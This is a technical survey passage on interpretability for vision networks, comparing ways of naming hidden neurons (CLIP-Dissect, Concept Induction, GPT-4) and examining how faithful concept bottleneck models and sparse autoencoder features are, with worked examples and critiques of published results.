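Broden's list, with fewer than half as many entries, did as well as the 3,000 common words, so the choice of words matters as well as their number. The jump in the last row occurs because that list includes the correct names. With a list of single words, the best possible name for the great white shark unit is "shark". Since CLIP-Dissect nearly always picks the correct name when it is on the list, most of the loss with common words probably comes from correct names being missing.

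Network Dissection scored 0.295 on this classifier, but it used both Broden's images and its concepts. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.395 with Broden's images and 20,000 common words. Of the two classifiers, therefore, only the scene classifier was tested with the same images and vocabulary for both methods.

### Why hidden units may be different

Training pushes an output unit to respond to a single class, and people chose the classes partly because they have names. A hidden unit has no such target, so it may respond to stripes or to several unrelated things. CLIP is also good at recognising ImageNet's objects. CLIP-Dissect's 95% accuracy on ImageNet output units therefore probably overstates its accuracy on hidden units.

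Oikarinen and Weng tried to test the names of hidden neurons without asking people to judge them. For each image, they found the neuron in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the predicted class, took its name and guessed the class with the most similar name. CLIP-Dissect's names gave the right class for 10.28% of images, Network Dissection's for 3.36% and MILAN's for 2.31%. Random guessing would be right for 0.1%.

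The test favours names that resemble class labels. If a neuron responds to wheels and contributes to a car class, "wheel" is a correct name but may lead to the wrong guess. Broden also lacks ImageNet's class names, which puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage again. The test is therefore more useful for checking whether the names carry any information than for comparing the sources.

The network's weights give better evidence that the names of hidden neurons carry information. Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP-Dissect's names for neurons in the last hidden layer with the true names of the output neurons. The larger the weight between two neurons, the closer their names tended to be in meaning. The correlation was only 0.120 over all 2 million weights, but 0.258 over the 50,000 largest. Names unrelated to the neurons would have given a correlation near zero.

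Neither result settles how CLIP compares with hand labels for naming hidden units. In *Beyond Top Activations*, the ranking of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on the ResNet-50 depended on whether SigLIP's estimates supplemented the human ratings.

### Three names for every neuron

The scene classifier that Dalal and colleagues used was the most accurate of six they had trained, a ResNet50V2 that classified 86.5% of validation images correctly. They named the 50 active neurons in its last hidden layer in three ways:

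- Concept Induction received the object tags of strongly and weakly activating images, together with the Wikipedia hierarchy.
- GPT-4 received the tags of the same strongly activating images, but of only one weakly activating image per scene class, because the full set was too long. The prompt asked for three objects or general scenarios that set the first group apart. According to the conference version, the researchers picked one of the three at random.
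- CLIP-Dissect received the images and its usual 20,000 words, but no tags.

The confirmation test used 80% of the Google pictures found under each name and required a response rate of at least 80%. For each of the six neurons in the table, the first percentage is the response rate, and the second is the share of pictures that activated the neuron among those found under the same method's other names.

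| Neuron | Concept Induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross_walk (89%, 29%) | Street Scene (92%, 30%) | restaurants (32%, 34%) |
| 3 | night_table (90%, 57%) | Bedroom (98%, 63%) | dresser (95%, 66%) |
| 16 | mountain, bushes (87%, 25%) | Urban Landscape (74%, 28%) | bathroom (2%, 32%) |
| 43 | central_reservation (96%, 85%) | Outdoor Urban Scene (91%, 58%) | highways (100%, 62%) |
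| 48 | road (100%, 74%) | Urban Street Scene (99%, 55%) | bedroom (9%, 60%) |
| 56 | flusher, soap_dish (90%, 64%) | Toilet Brush (95%, 35%) | bedroom (2%, 46%) |

A Mann-Whitney test on the remaining 20% of the pictures ranked them by activation and checked whether those found under the neuron's own name tended to rank higher than the others.

### The winner depends on the count

Dalal and colleagues conclude that Concept Induction performed best because it produced the most distinct confirmed names. More neurons had confirmed names from GPT-4, but many of those neurons shared a name. The first four rows below use the paper's criteria, and the last two apply stricter criteria to the same results.

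| What is counted | Concept Induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed name | 20 | 27 | 8 |
| Distinct confirmed names | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| Neurons that also passed the Mann-Whitney test | 19 | 25 | 8 |
| Distinct names that also passed | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Distinct names with a response rate of at least 90% | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| Distinct confirmed names for which under half of the other pictures activated the neuron | 7 | 12 | 1 |

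Counting distinct names has some value, because a reader can't tell four neurons apart if they are all called "Living Room". But the count also rewards a varied vocabulary. Concept Induction gave the 50 neurons 46 different names, while GPT-4 gave them 22. Different wordings also inflate GPT-4's total, since "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene" count as two names.

Some of the published totals are wrong. The first version of the paper reports that 19 distinct names from Concept Induction passed both tests. But "skyscraper" appears twice and "building" failed the Mann-Whitney test, which leaves 18, the number in the conference version. Both versions report that 12 names from GPT-4 passed, but the correct number is 14. "Living Room" and "Urban Street Scene" each failed for one neuron but passed for others.

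"Urban Street Scene" may have failed on neuron 31 only because of a misprint. The reported z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.0164, not the printed 0.164. With that correction, 26 of the neurons named by GPT-4 would pass.

Another comparison mixes the two ways of counting. Dalal and colleagues call a concept "high-relevance" if at least 90% of the held-back pictures activated the neuron, and they report 14 such concepts for Concept Induction, 10 for GPT-4 and 4 for CLIP-Dissect. The Concept Induction figure counts neurons, including both called "skyscraper", while the other two count each name once. GPT-4 has 19 when counted by neuron.

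### What confirmation leaves out

The 80% rule depends only on how often a neuron activates for pictures found under the proposed name. Neuron 43 activated for 95.5% of the pictures found under "central_reservation", so the name passed, even though the neuron also activated for 85.0% of the other pictures. Any name would pass for a neuron that activated for every picture.

The Mann-Whitney test takes the other pictures into account, but it tests only whether there is a difference, so a small one can pass. Neuron 18's name, "slope", passed with a p-value of 0.02, though its z-score corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.60. "Central_reservation" has a higher AUROC, about 0.78, because the neuron responds much more strongly to those pictures, even though it responds at least weakly to nearly everything.

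The average gap between the two percentages gives a fairer comparison of the confirmed names. It is 36 percentage points for Concept Induction, 43 for GPT-4 and 40 for CLIP-Dissect. Each method's "other pictures" come from its own other names, so those for GPT-4's "Street Scene" include pictures found under "Urban Street Scene" and "Cityscape". This probably makes GPT-4's gap smaller than it would be if all three methods shared one set of pictures.

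Confirmation also required only an activation above zero, as the error-margin study indicates, rather than the 80% of the maximum given in the captions. The figures for neuron 43 also support this. Of the held-back pictures for other names, 85.4% "activated" it, and the median activation was 3.60. If the threshold were 80%, the maximum could be at most 4.50, but the median for central reservations alone was 8.08.

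### Unequal information

Concept Induction and GPT-4 both used object tags that people had added to the photographs, while CLIP-Dissect worked from the images themselves. ADE20K is also unusually well suited to methods that need tags, because an expert outlined and named its objects. Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect differ in their labels, vocabulary and matching rule, so comparing them can't show how much the ontology contributed.

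Comparing Concept Induction with GPT-4 comes closer to isolating the ontology's effect, since both started from the same tags of strongly activating images. GPT-4 successfully named more neurons, even though it had far fewer weakly activating images for comparison. If the two tag-based methods are better than CLIP-Dissect on this network, the tags may explain more of the advantage than the ontology does.

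GPT-4 had a different advantage, because its prompt allowed general scenarios. Of its 27 confirmed neurons, 22 got a name that refers to one of the network's scene classes, such as "Bathroom" or "Urban Street Scene". The neurons come just before the output, so we would expect pictures of whole scenes to activate them. Concept Induction had only object tags, so it gave indoor neurons names like "teapot, saucepan", though it could still suggest "skyscraper", which is both an object and a scene.

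A broad name can be correct without identifying what distinguishes a neuron. "Cross_walk" and "Street Scene" have almost the same percentages for neuron 1. Determining which name is better would require pictures of streets without crosswalks and of crosswalks away from ordinary streets.

### Why CLIP-Dissect did so badly

CLIP-Dissect's results on this network look too poor to be typical. For 31 of its 48 neurons, the response rate was lower for pictures of the named concept than for other pictures, compared with 11 of 50 for Concept Induction and 4 of 50 for GPT-4. Random names would produce this result for roughly half of the neurons.

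CLIP-Dissect's name for neuron 48, "bedroom", is especially odd. The neuron activated for every picture of a road but only 9% of the bedroom pictures, so the images that activated it most can hardly have been bedrooms. A lack of suitable words can't explain the name either, because CLIP-Dissect used "road", "street" and "highway" for other neurons.

One possible explanation is that the activations were matched to the wrong images or neurons. The published results contain bookkeeping errors, such as listing "bathroom" with four different numbers of pictures when all its percentages are consistent with 150 pictures. This doesn't prove that the names were affected, but rerunning CLIP-Dissect on the same network would test it. Until someone does, the eight confirmed neurons are weak evidence about how good CLIP is as a source of names.

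### Linear probes

Dalal and colleagues also tested whether the layer as a whole contains information about each concept. For each one, they trained two classifiers on the activations of all 64 neurons to tell pictures with the concept from pictures without it. One was a linear probe, which has a linear boundary, and the other had a curved boundary.

| Method | Concepts tested | Average accuracy, linear | Average accuracy, curved |
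|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 69 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 87.6% | 88.9% |

Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect did not differ significantly with either kind of boundary. Concept Induction beat GPT-4 only with the linear boundary (p = 0.03), and CLIP-Dissect beat GPT-4 only with the curved one (p = 0.049). Two results like these out of six comparisons are not strong evidence.

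Dalal and colleagues argue that CLIP-Dissect's average benefits from its shorter list. Concept Induction's linear average rose to 96.0% when they kept only its 22 best concepts. But picking the best 22 of 69 concepts would raise the average of almost any list, so the increase is weak evidence for comparing the methods.

A bigger problem is that high accuracy doesn't mean a name fits a neuron. The linear probe for "Dallas" was 95% accurate and the one for "Mississauga" 93%, probably because pictures of cities are easy to tell from pictures of furniture. The probe for "fire hydrant" reached 92.5%, although only 6% of the fire-hydrant pictures activated the neuron with that name. The layer can contain the information needed to recognise fire hydrants without having a fire-hydrant neuron.

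"Dallas" isn't among CLIP-Dissect's names for the 48 neurons in its results. It may have come from a neuron that never activated, since CLIP-Dissect returns a word for every neuron. GPT-4's average is lower partly because of vague names such as "Indoor Home Setting", whose probe was 67% accurate.

### The 2026 version

In the journal article *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) combine this comparison with their later work. They repeat the totals of distinct confirmed names and the caption with the 80% threshold. Bergamin, one of the journal's reviewers, asked for a clear account of the study's limits, including its need for labelled data, its single dataset and its focus on one neuron at a time.

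The article also reports a study in which online workers judged explanations of what separates two groups of images. They found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than Concept Induction's, and concepts written by people better than either. Ease of understanding is an advantage if the names are for non-specialists, but an easily understood name can still be wrong for the neuron.

Dalal and colleagues also credit only Concept Induction with measuring both "precision and recall". Both can be calculated for names from any source, so this is a difference in the tests they ran rather than in the methods.

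### Choosing a source

Dalal and colleagues recommend CLIP-Dissect or GPT-4 when time is short and a general description is enough, and Concept Induction for detailed work in a specialist field. This advice makes practical sense, because an ontology can supply technical names and the relations between them. But the comparison doesn't show that Concept Induction's names are more accurate, and it doesn't include a specialist field.

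It is better to start from the information already available. If the probe images have reliable tags, trying both an ontology and a language model on them takes little effort. If they have no tags, CLIP can produce a first set of names before anyone pays for labelling. Either way, all the candidate names can be scored on the same new images, so that each method isn't judged against its own set of comparison images.

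| | Hand-labelled set | CLIP | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Labels or outlines for every concept in the probe images | Probe images, a word list and an image-text model that knows the subject | Object tags for the probe images and a hierarchy whose class names match them |
| Main cost | Human labelling, plus more than four hours to name five layers of a ResNet-50 with Network Dissection | Under four minutes for the same layers | Human tagging, filling in missing tags and linking them to classes |
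| What it can name | Only labelled concepts, which can include colours, textures and parts | Anything on the list that CLIP recognises, even if the probe images don't show it | Tagged objects, their broader classes and combinations of them |
| Typical mistakes | The nearest available label when the right one is missing | Related or overly general words, such as "zebra" for stripes | Objects that happen to appear together in the top images, such as "paper_towels, jar" |
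| How to trace a mistake | Compare the unit's active areas with the labels | Look at the top images and add missing words, since CLIP gives no reasons for its scores | Check which tags led to the name, then correct them and search again |

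## Training concept detectors without labels for the task

The naming methods so far start with a unit and look for a word that fits it. Another approach is to start with a word, such as "striped", and train a unit to respond to it. In a concept bottleneck model, such units score an image for each named concept, and a classifier then predicts the class from those scores alone. A bird classifier of this kind might use scores for "red wing" and "curved beak" to predict the species.

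Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. It is appealing because a user can read the scores behind a prediction and correct any score that is wrong. Both uses depend on each score measuring the concept it is named after. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) consider a "curved beak" score that actually follows the species as a whole (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*). The classifier has learned to treat this score as evidence about the species, so a user who corrects it after looking at the beak may change the prediction in a way that makes no sense.

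The original design needs concept labels for the task's own images, and few datasets have them. Most current versions therefore get the labels elsewhere.

### Adding a bottleneck to an existing network

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adds named concepts to a network that someone has already trained:

1. The network, which stays frozen, turns an image into a vector of activations a with d entries.
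2. A concept projection turns a into K concept scores, ĉ = Θa. Each row of the matrix Θ is a direction in activation space and carries the name of one concept.
3. A linear classifier predicts the class from ĉ.

Only Θ and the final classifier need training. Each row of Θ has its name before training starts, so whether the name fits depends on the labels used to train that row. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) calls a projection faithful if its scores have the smallest possible expected error against the true concept labels on the task's images.

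One way to train the projection is to use an existing labelled concept set such as Broden. For each concept, the weights of a linear classifier trained on Broden's labels become a row of Θ.

The other way is to have a model label the task's own images. Label-Free CBM computes the CLIP score of every training image for every concept and trains Θ to produce scores that follow the same pattern. It cubes the values before comparing them, which gives the strongest matches more influence. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any phrase, and sets the surrogate label to 1 if the detector draws a box for the concept with enough confidence, and to 0 otherwise. A multimodal language model can also supply labels by answering yes or no for each concept. Rao and colleagues' Discover-then-Name needs no concept labels, because its bottleneck consists of sparse autoencoder latents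 that are named afterwards.

### Why random concepts work almost as well

Researchers usually judge these models by how well they predict the class, but a model can do this with meaningless concepts. Suppose a network has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and someone picks the weights of two concepts at random:

"striped" = 2a₁ + a₂

"blue" = a₁ + a₂.

Subtracting the "blue" score from the "striped" score gives a₁, and subtracting the "striped" score from twice the "blue" score gives a₂. The final classifier can therefore undo the bottleneck and make the same predictions as the original network, although neither score is related to stripes or the colour blue.

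Schmalwasser and colleagues extend this argument to larger networks. Suppose the activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, so that a = Uz for some shorter vector z with m entries. A random K × d matrix P gives the scores c = Pa = PUz. If K is at least m, this equation almost certainly has a unique solution for z, and

a = U(PU)⁺c,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. If the original network computes its class scores as Wa, a linear classifier with the weights WU(PU)⁺ reproduces them exactly. This takes only m random concepts, however many neurons the layer has.

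Real activations probably lie near a curved surface instead. If so, the number of random concepts needed to preserve the distances between activations grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Recovering the activations may also require a nonlinear classifier.

On bird photographs, drawn shapes and two sets of everyday pictures, classification accuracy rose with the number of random concepts until it approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Concepts from Broden, ConceptNet and GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than the same number of random ones, so high classification accuracy is no evidence that the concept names are right.

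### When the borrowed images look different

A direction that detects stripes in Broden's photographs may not detect them in the images of the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known result about learning from one set of data and predicting on another:

task error ≤ error on the borrowed set + ½D + s + λ.

D measures how much the two sets of images differ, s allows for the limited number of images, and λ is the combined error of the single projection that works best on both sets.

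To estimate D, they train a classifier to tell the borrowed images from the task's images by their activations. If its error rate is ε,

D ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and D is 0. If it never makes a mistake, D is 2 and the right-hand side of the bound is at least 1. The error can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case. A high D is only a warning, because the classifier may be using a difference that has no effect on the concept, such as the colour of the background.

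One direction may not detect "striped" in both sets, because the network may represent striped fabric and striped squares differently. The argument for treating λ as negligible is therefore incomplete, since it is based on the word meaning the same thing in both sets.

The estimate is useful because it needs no concept labels for the task. Across four sets of drawn shapes, D correlated with the change in the projection's error between the borrowed set and the task at above 0.9. The correlation was above 0.85 in a test with Broden and CUB, a standard dataset of bird photographs. Both tests also paired each set with itself. D and the change in error should both be close to zero for these pairs, which probably raised the correlations.

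In the test with CUB, when Broden was the borrowed set, the images with a concept came from Broden and those without it came from CUB. A detector can separate these two groups by Broden's style of photograph alone, so it is safer to take both groups from the same source.

### When surrogate labels are wrong in a systematic way

Surrogate labels avoid this mismatch because they are labels for the task's own images, but some of them are wrong. To find out when the errors matter, let c be the true label for a concept, c̃ the surrogate label, ĉ the projection's score and aⱼ the activation of neuron j.

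1. Training on surrogate labels adjusts the weights until the average of (ĉ − c̃)aⱼ over the images is zero for every neuron. This holds for the usual loss functions, squared error and cross-entropy.
2. Training on true labels would instead make the average of (ĉ − c)aⱼ zero.
3. Since ĉ − c = (ĉ − c̃) + (c̃ − c), the result of step 1 also satisfies step 2 only if the average of (c̃ − c)aⱼ is zero for every neuron.

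The labelling error, c̃ − c, harms the detector only when it correlates with some neuron's activation. Suppose a model labels every picture of water "boat". The error is 1 for pictures of water without a boat and 0 for all others, so its average product with a water neuron's activation is positive. Training then gives that neuron too much weight, and the "boat" detector partly detects water.

Schmalwasser and colleagues use randomly flipped labels as their example of harmless errors. Strictly speaking, these errors don't satisfy the condition in step 3, because a flip can only lower a label of 1 and raise a label of 0, so the error depends on the concept. They still do little harm, because they make the scores less extreme but the scores still depend only on the concept. For example, if 25% of the labels are flipped, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images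 without it.

### The test on drawn shapes

The clearest test used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which every concept label is known. Its pictures show simple objects, such as a red striped square, on a white background. The frozen network had learned to recognise objects in pictures containing several of them, and the new task was to sort pictures of one object into 36 classes.

Schmalwasser and colleagues gave the same concept scores to two classifiers. One learned from the scores in the usual way. The other applied the true rule connecting concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if the scores measured the concepts they were named after. The table gives the fraction of correct answers.

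| Labels used to train the projection | Concepts | Classes, trained classifier | Classes, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, the task's images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, images where all objects share the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True labels, images where at least one object has it | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| True labels, visually different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 25% of true labels flipped, the task's images | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
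| CLIP (Label-Free CBM) | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 (Label-Free CBM) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect every time, so its accuracy hid all the failures. When the projection was trained on visually different images, such as abstract patterns, it identified 98% of the concepts correctly in that domain, but applying the true rule to its predictions on the task got only 21% of the classes right. Flipping a quarter of the labels did far less damage than using CLIP's labels.

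The accuracy of the concept scores can also mislead. The model trained on Grounding DINO's labels got 85% of the concepts right, but the true rule, applied to its predictions, did barely better than guessing, which would be right for one image in 36. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present. Such misses lower accuracy only a little because most concepts are probably absent from most of these pictures.

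The directions learned from the flipped labels had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 to the reference directions, yet they identified 98% of the concepts correctly. Two directions can therefore be almost at right angles and still detect the same concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar angles between directions learned from two datasets, but those angles don't prove that either direction is wrong.

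Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the labelling models by measuring the correlation between labelling errors and activations. The average was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO therefore ranks best by this measure, although the three values are very close and it has the worst result in the table. Correlation also ignores the size of the errors, while the average product in step 3 increases with it, so the correlation and the size of the errors should be read together. Calculating either one requires some true labels.

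Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failure to the difference between drawn shapes on a white background and the natural images these models learned from. Its score of 0.04 is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on photographs. The experiment does show that a bottleneck can fail almost completely without any loss of class accuracy.

### Surrogate labels on more realistic images

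In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) compared concept scores with human labels on rendered 3D objects, celebrity faces, skin lesions and CUB's birds. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. LaBo uses CLIP scores directly as its bottleneck, and VH-CBM is the paper's own method.

| Dataset | LaBo | Label-Free CBM | VLG-CBM | VH-CBM, 340 labelled images | Ordinary model, all labels |
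|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D objects | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Birds | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Grounding DINO's labels gave excellent results on birds but no better than chance on skin lesions. Even a labelling model with a good reputation therefore needs to be checked on the images in question.

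VH-CBM uses CLIP's image embeddings but not its scores for words. People label 340 images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the concepts in a new image from the labelled images with similar embeddings. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, which Debole and colleagues used to choose the concepts that people should label next.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the human labels. An ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on 340 labelled images also beat all three surrogate methods on every dataset except birds, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.92. For many projects, labelling a few hundred images would be a better use of resources than a more elaborate labelling model.

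### Why scores on CUB need care

VLG-CBM's result on birds may look better than it is because of how researchers usually prepare CUB. The dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and one online worker labelled each photograph. The standard version keeps 112 of the 312 labelled attributes and takes a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species gets the same labels. A model that recognises the species can then get every concept right without detecting any of them.

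Saralajew and colleagues found that these species-wide labels matched the labels of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. For example, a bird's legs may be hidden, or females may differ in colour from males. A concept bottleneck model that reaches 95% concept accuracy on the species-wide labels must therefore be marking some concepts as present when they aren't visible in the picture.

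They also trained classifiers to predict the species from each photograph's true labels. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, whereas many concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. The labels contain mistakes, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but the gap suggests that the models use much more than the named concepts.

To find out where the extra information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues restricted what each concept score could depend on. A linear classifier could predict the species with 72% accuracy when the scores came from a standard network that uses the whole image. Accuracy fell to 43% when each score came from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. Changing the network may have had other effects, but most of the extra information seems to come from outside the patch that the concept should occupy.

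Class information that enters the scores in this way is called leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty during training if a score contains more information about the class than its concept label does. On 15 of CUB's species, the paper's measure of leakage was 0.026 for its own model and 0.063 for Label-Free CBM. Class accuracy was 79.3% for its own model and 69.8% for Label-Free CBM.

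On news articles with pictures, theirs was the only method whose predictions kept improving as they replaced more of the model's concept scores with "correct" ones. But these "correct" scores were similarity scores from CLIP and a text model. The result shows that the bottleneck matches its surrogate labels, which may still be wrong about the pictures.

### Does CLIP respond to the concept or the class?

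CLIP associates concepts with classes, which is a likely source of systematic errors. It may give a photograph of a fox a high score for "tail" even if the tail is out of view. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with three groups of images for each concept: images that show the concept, from a class that usually has it; images of the same class that don't show it; and images of a class that never has it. The table gives the average CLIP scores, multiplied by 100.

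| Dataset | Usual class, concept visible | Usual class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The scores depended much more on the class than on whether the concept was visible. The failure rate is how often a group without the concept had a higher average score than the group with it. For the birds it was about half, which is the rate expected from a score unrelated to the concept's presence.

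These are averages over groups, so they don't give the error rate for a single image. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to CLIP because the images that don't show a part include more close-ups, which Kazmierczak and colleagues think raised those images' scores. Still, a good detector of visible parts should not come so close to chance.

They propose a correction called CHILI, which removes the part of the CLIP score that comes from the surroundings:

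1. Split the score into contributions from each attention head at each position in the image. This is possible because CLIP's image encoder adds up the outputs of its heads.
2. Smooth each head's map to remove isolated extreme values, which usually don't correspond to anything at that position.
3. Compare the maps with human outlines of the concepts, and give each head a weight that increases with the overlap.
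4. Add up the weighted contributions to get a new score.

The AUROC for detecting whether a concept was visible in images of its usual class rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.587 on monuments, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on birds. Class accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three. CHILI requires no further training of CLIP, but it needs images with the concepts outlined, and anyone who has those could use them to train the concept detectors directly.

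### Tying concepts to image regions

Several methods from 2026 try to make each concept score depend on the right part of the image. Restricting a score to a small patch does not ensure this. Saralajew and colleagues checked where their patch-based scores were highest, and counted a hit if that position was close to the body part named in the concept. With species-wide labels, 80% of head concepts were hits but only 18% of body concepts. The model had learned to judge the body, wings and tail from the head, which is the easiest way to recognise a species. With labels for individual photographs, 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts were hits, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

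Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, instead use regions that people have marked. Their method, EA-CBM, divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid, computes a map of evidence for each concept, and takes the average of the map as the concept's score. Training adds three requirements to the usual ones:

- The features inside a marked region must match the region's own concept better than any other.
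- The evidence must be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
- Blurring the region must lower the score more than blurring another part of the same object.

EA-CBM needs the marked regions only for training. In the tests, the researchers placed a 90 × 90 pixel window around the point that contributed most to a concept's score, and counted a hit if the window touched the marked region. Across six datasets, the hit rate was 83.2% to 99.9% for EA-CBM, 34.3% to 91.3% for Label-Free CBM, and 17.5% to 61.8% for VLG-CBM. With concept labels and regions for only 5% of the training images, EA-CBM still beat all 12 other methods on every dataset.

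The comparison favours EA-CBM, because most of the other methods had no marked regions to learn from. The test is also lenient, since the window covers about a sixth of the image. But removing EA-CBM's three extra requirements lowered its hit rate by 35 to 81 percentage points, while hardly changing its accuracy on classes and concepts. A model can therefore predict concepts about as well from the wrong regions as from the right ones, and a test of location is needed to tell which it used.

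A detector that looks in the right place can still be wrong about whether the concept is present. On CUB, EA-CBM's hit rate was 98.4%, but its average precision for concepts was only 32.1%, barely above the next best method's 31.6%. The hit rate includes only images that contain the concept, so it doesn't measure whether a detector also responds when the concept is absent, as CLIP did. Anyone who trains such a detector should also test it on images of the class that usually has the concept, but with the concept out of view.

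## Testing a name by changing the image

Photographs of birds with their tails out of view can show that a supposed "tail" detector actually responds to the species, but many concepts have no such photographs. Suppose a unit is active on most birds with a striped belly and on few others. It may respond to the stripes, to the few species that have them, or to the reeds where those species live. More photographs of the same species can't distinguish these explanations. Neither can CoSy's generated pictures, because an image of a striped belly also includes a particular kind of bird and a background. A stronger test changes the belly from solid to striped in a photograph of one bird, leaves everything else the same, and checks whether the unit's activation rises.

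This test is still needed even when we know where in the image a unit is active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that a vision transformer mixes information from the whole image, so the active patch may only accompany the real cause. For example, a latent that might be mistaken for an open-mouth detector also needed eyes and a nose to activate, as in a roaring face.

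### Familiar birds with one unfamiliar attribute

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 pictures of 33 bird species, each with one attribute its species doesn't have, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A standard concept bottleneck model got 95.9% of the tested attributes right on CUB's photographs. On the generated pictures, it detected the new attribute only 40.8% of the time, compared with 94.0% for people. For the blue jay with the yellow crown, a model returned exactly the attributes of an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown.

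CLIP and similar models had to choose among attributes of one kind, such as all the crown colours. They chose correctly for 39.2% to 46.8% of the pictures, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. One version of CLIP chose the species' usual attribute, which was no longer in the picture, 27% of the time. CLIP is therefore unreliable for testing whether a unit responds to the attribute or the species.

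### Pairs of images that differ in one concept

SUB has no picture of the same bird before the change. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces two sets of image pairs for testing sparse autoencoders.

The first, synCUB, has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. An image editor, FLUX.2, receives a photograph from CUB, a second photograph showing the desired attribute, and an instruction to change nothing else. Each edit replaces one attribute with another, such as a solid breast with a spotted one.

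The second, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. The editor removes every object of one kind, such as all the umbrellas. Klotz and colleagues didn't add objects, because putting a car where a table stood would produce an implausible scene.

### Matching an attribute to a group of latents

An autoencoder may split "striped belly" across several latents, perhaps one for sparrows and one for wrens. Klotz and colleagues therefore match each human-annotated attribute to a small group of latents, using a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

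1. Count a latent as active on an image if its activation is above zero.
2. Pick the latent that best matches the images with the attribute. The measure is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to the concept share than to the response rate.
3. Set aside the images that this latent covers, and pick the latent that best matches the remaining ones.
4. Stop when another latent no longer raises the F1 of the whole group, or when the group has three latents.

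The group counts as active if any of its latents is active. Suppose images 1 to 5 of eight show a striped belly, and the autoencoder has four latents.

| Latent | Active on images | F1 | F0.5 | F0.5 for images 4 and 5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 8 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |
| C | 2, 3 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0 |
| D | 4, 5, 6 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The procedure picks B first, which leaves the striped bellies in images 4 and 5 uncovered. D fits these best, although it had the lowest score at the start. Together, B and D are active on images 1 to 6, and the F1 rises from 0.75 to 0.91. The procedure then stops because every striped belly is covered. Taking the two latents with the highest F0.5 would have given B and C, although C adds nothing to B, and taking the single latent with the highest F1 would have given A, which is active on every image.

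The procedure combines latents only with OR, so it can't handle a concept split across latents that must be active together. Klotz and colleagues give the example of one latent for stripes and another for bellies, which together encode "striped belly". A group that is active when either latent is active would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies.

### The perturbation score

Matching uses ordinary photographs, so a good match is still only a correlation. The edited pairs test whether the group responds in the right direction. For each pair, the response of a group is

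δ = (1 if the group is active after the edit, otherwise 0) − (1 if it was active before, otherwise 0).

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average response of the groups for the added attributes, and Δ_rem is the average for the removed ones. Suppose 100 edits turn a solid belly into a striped one. The "striped" group switches on in 30 pairs and off in 10, so Δ_add is 0.20. The "solid" group switches off in 25 pairs and on in 5, so Δ_rem is −0.20 and the score is 0.40. A group that is always active, like latent A, scores 0.

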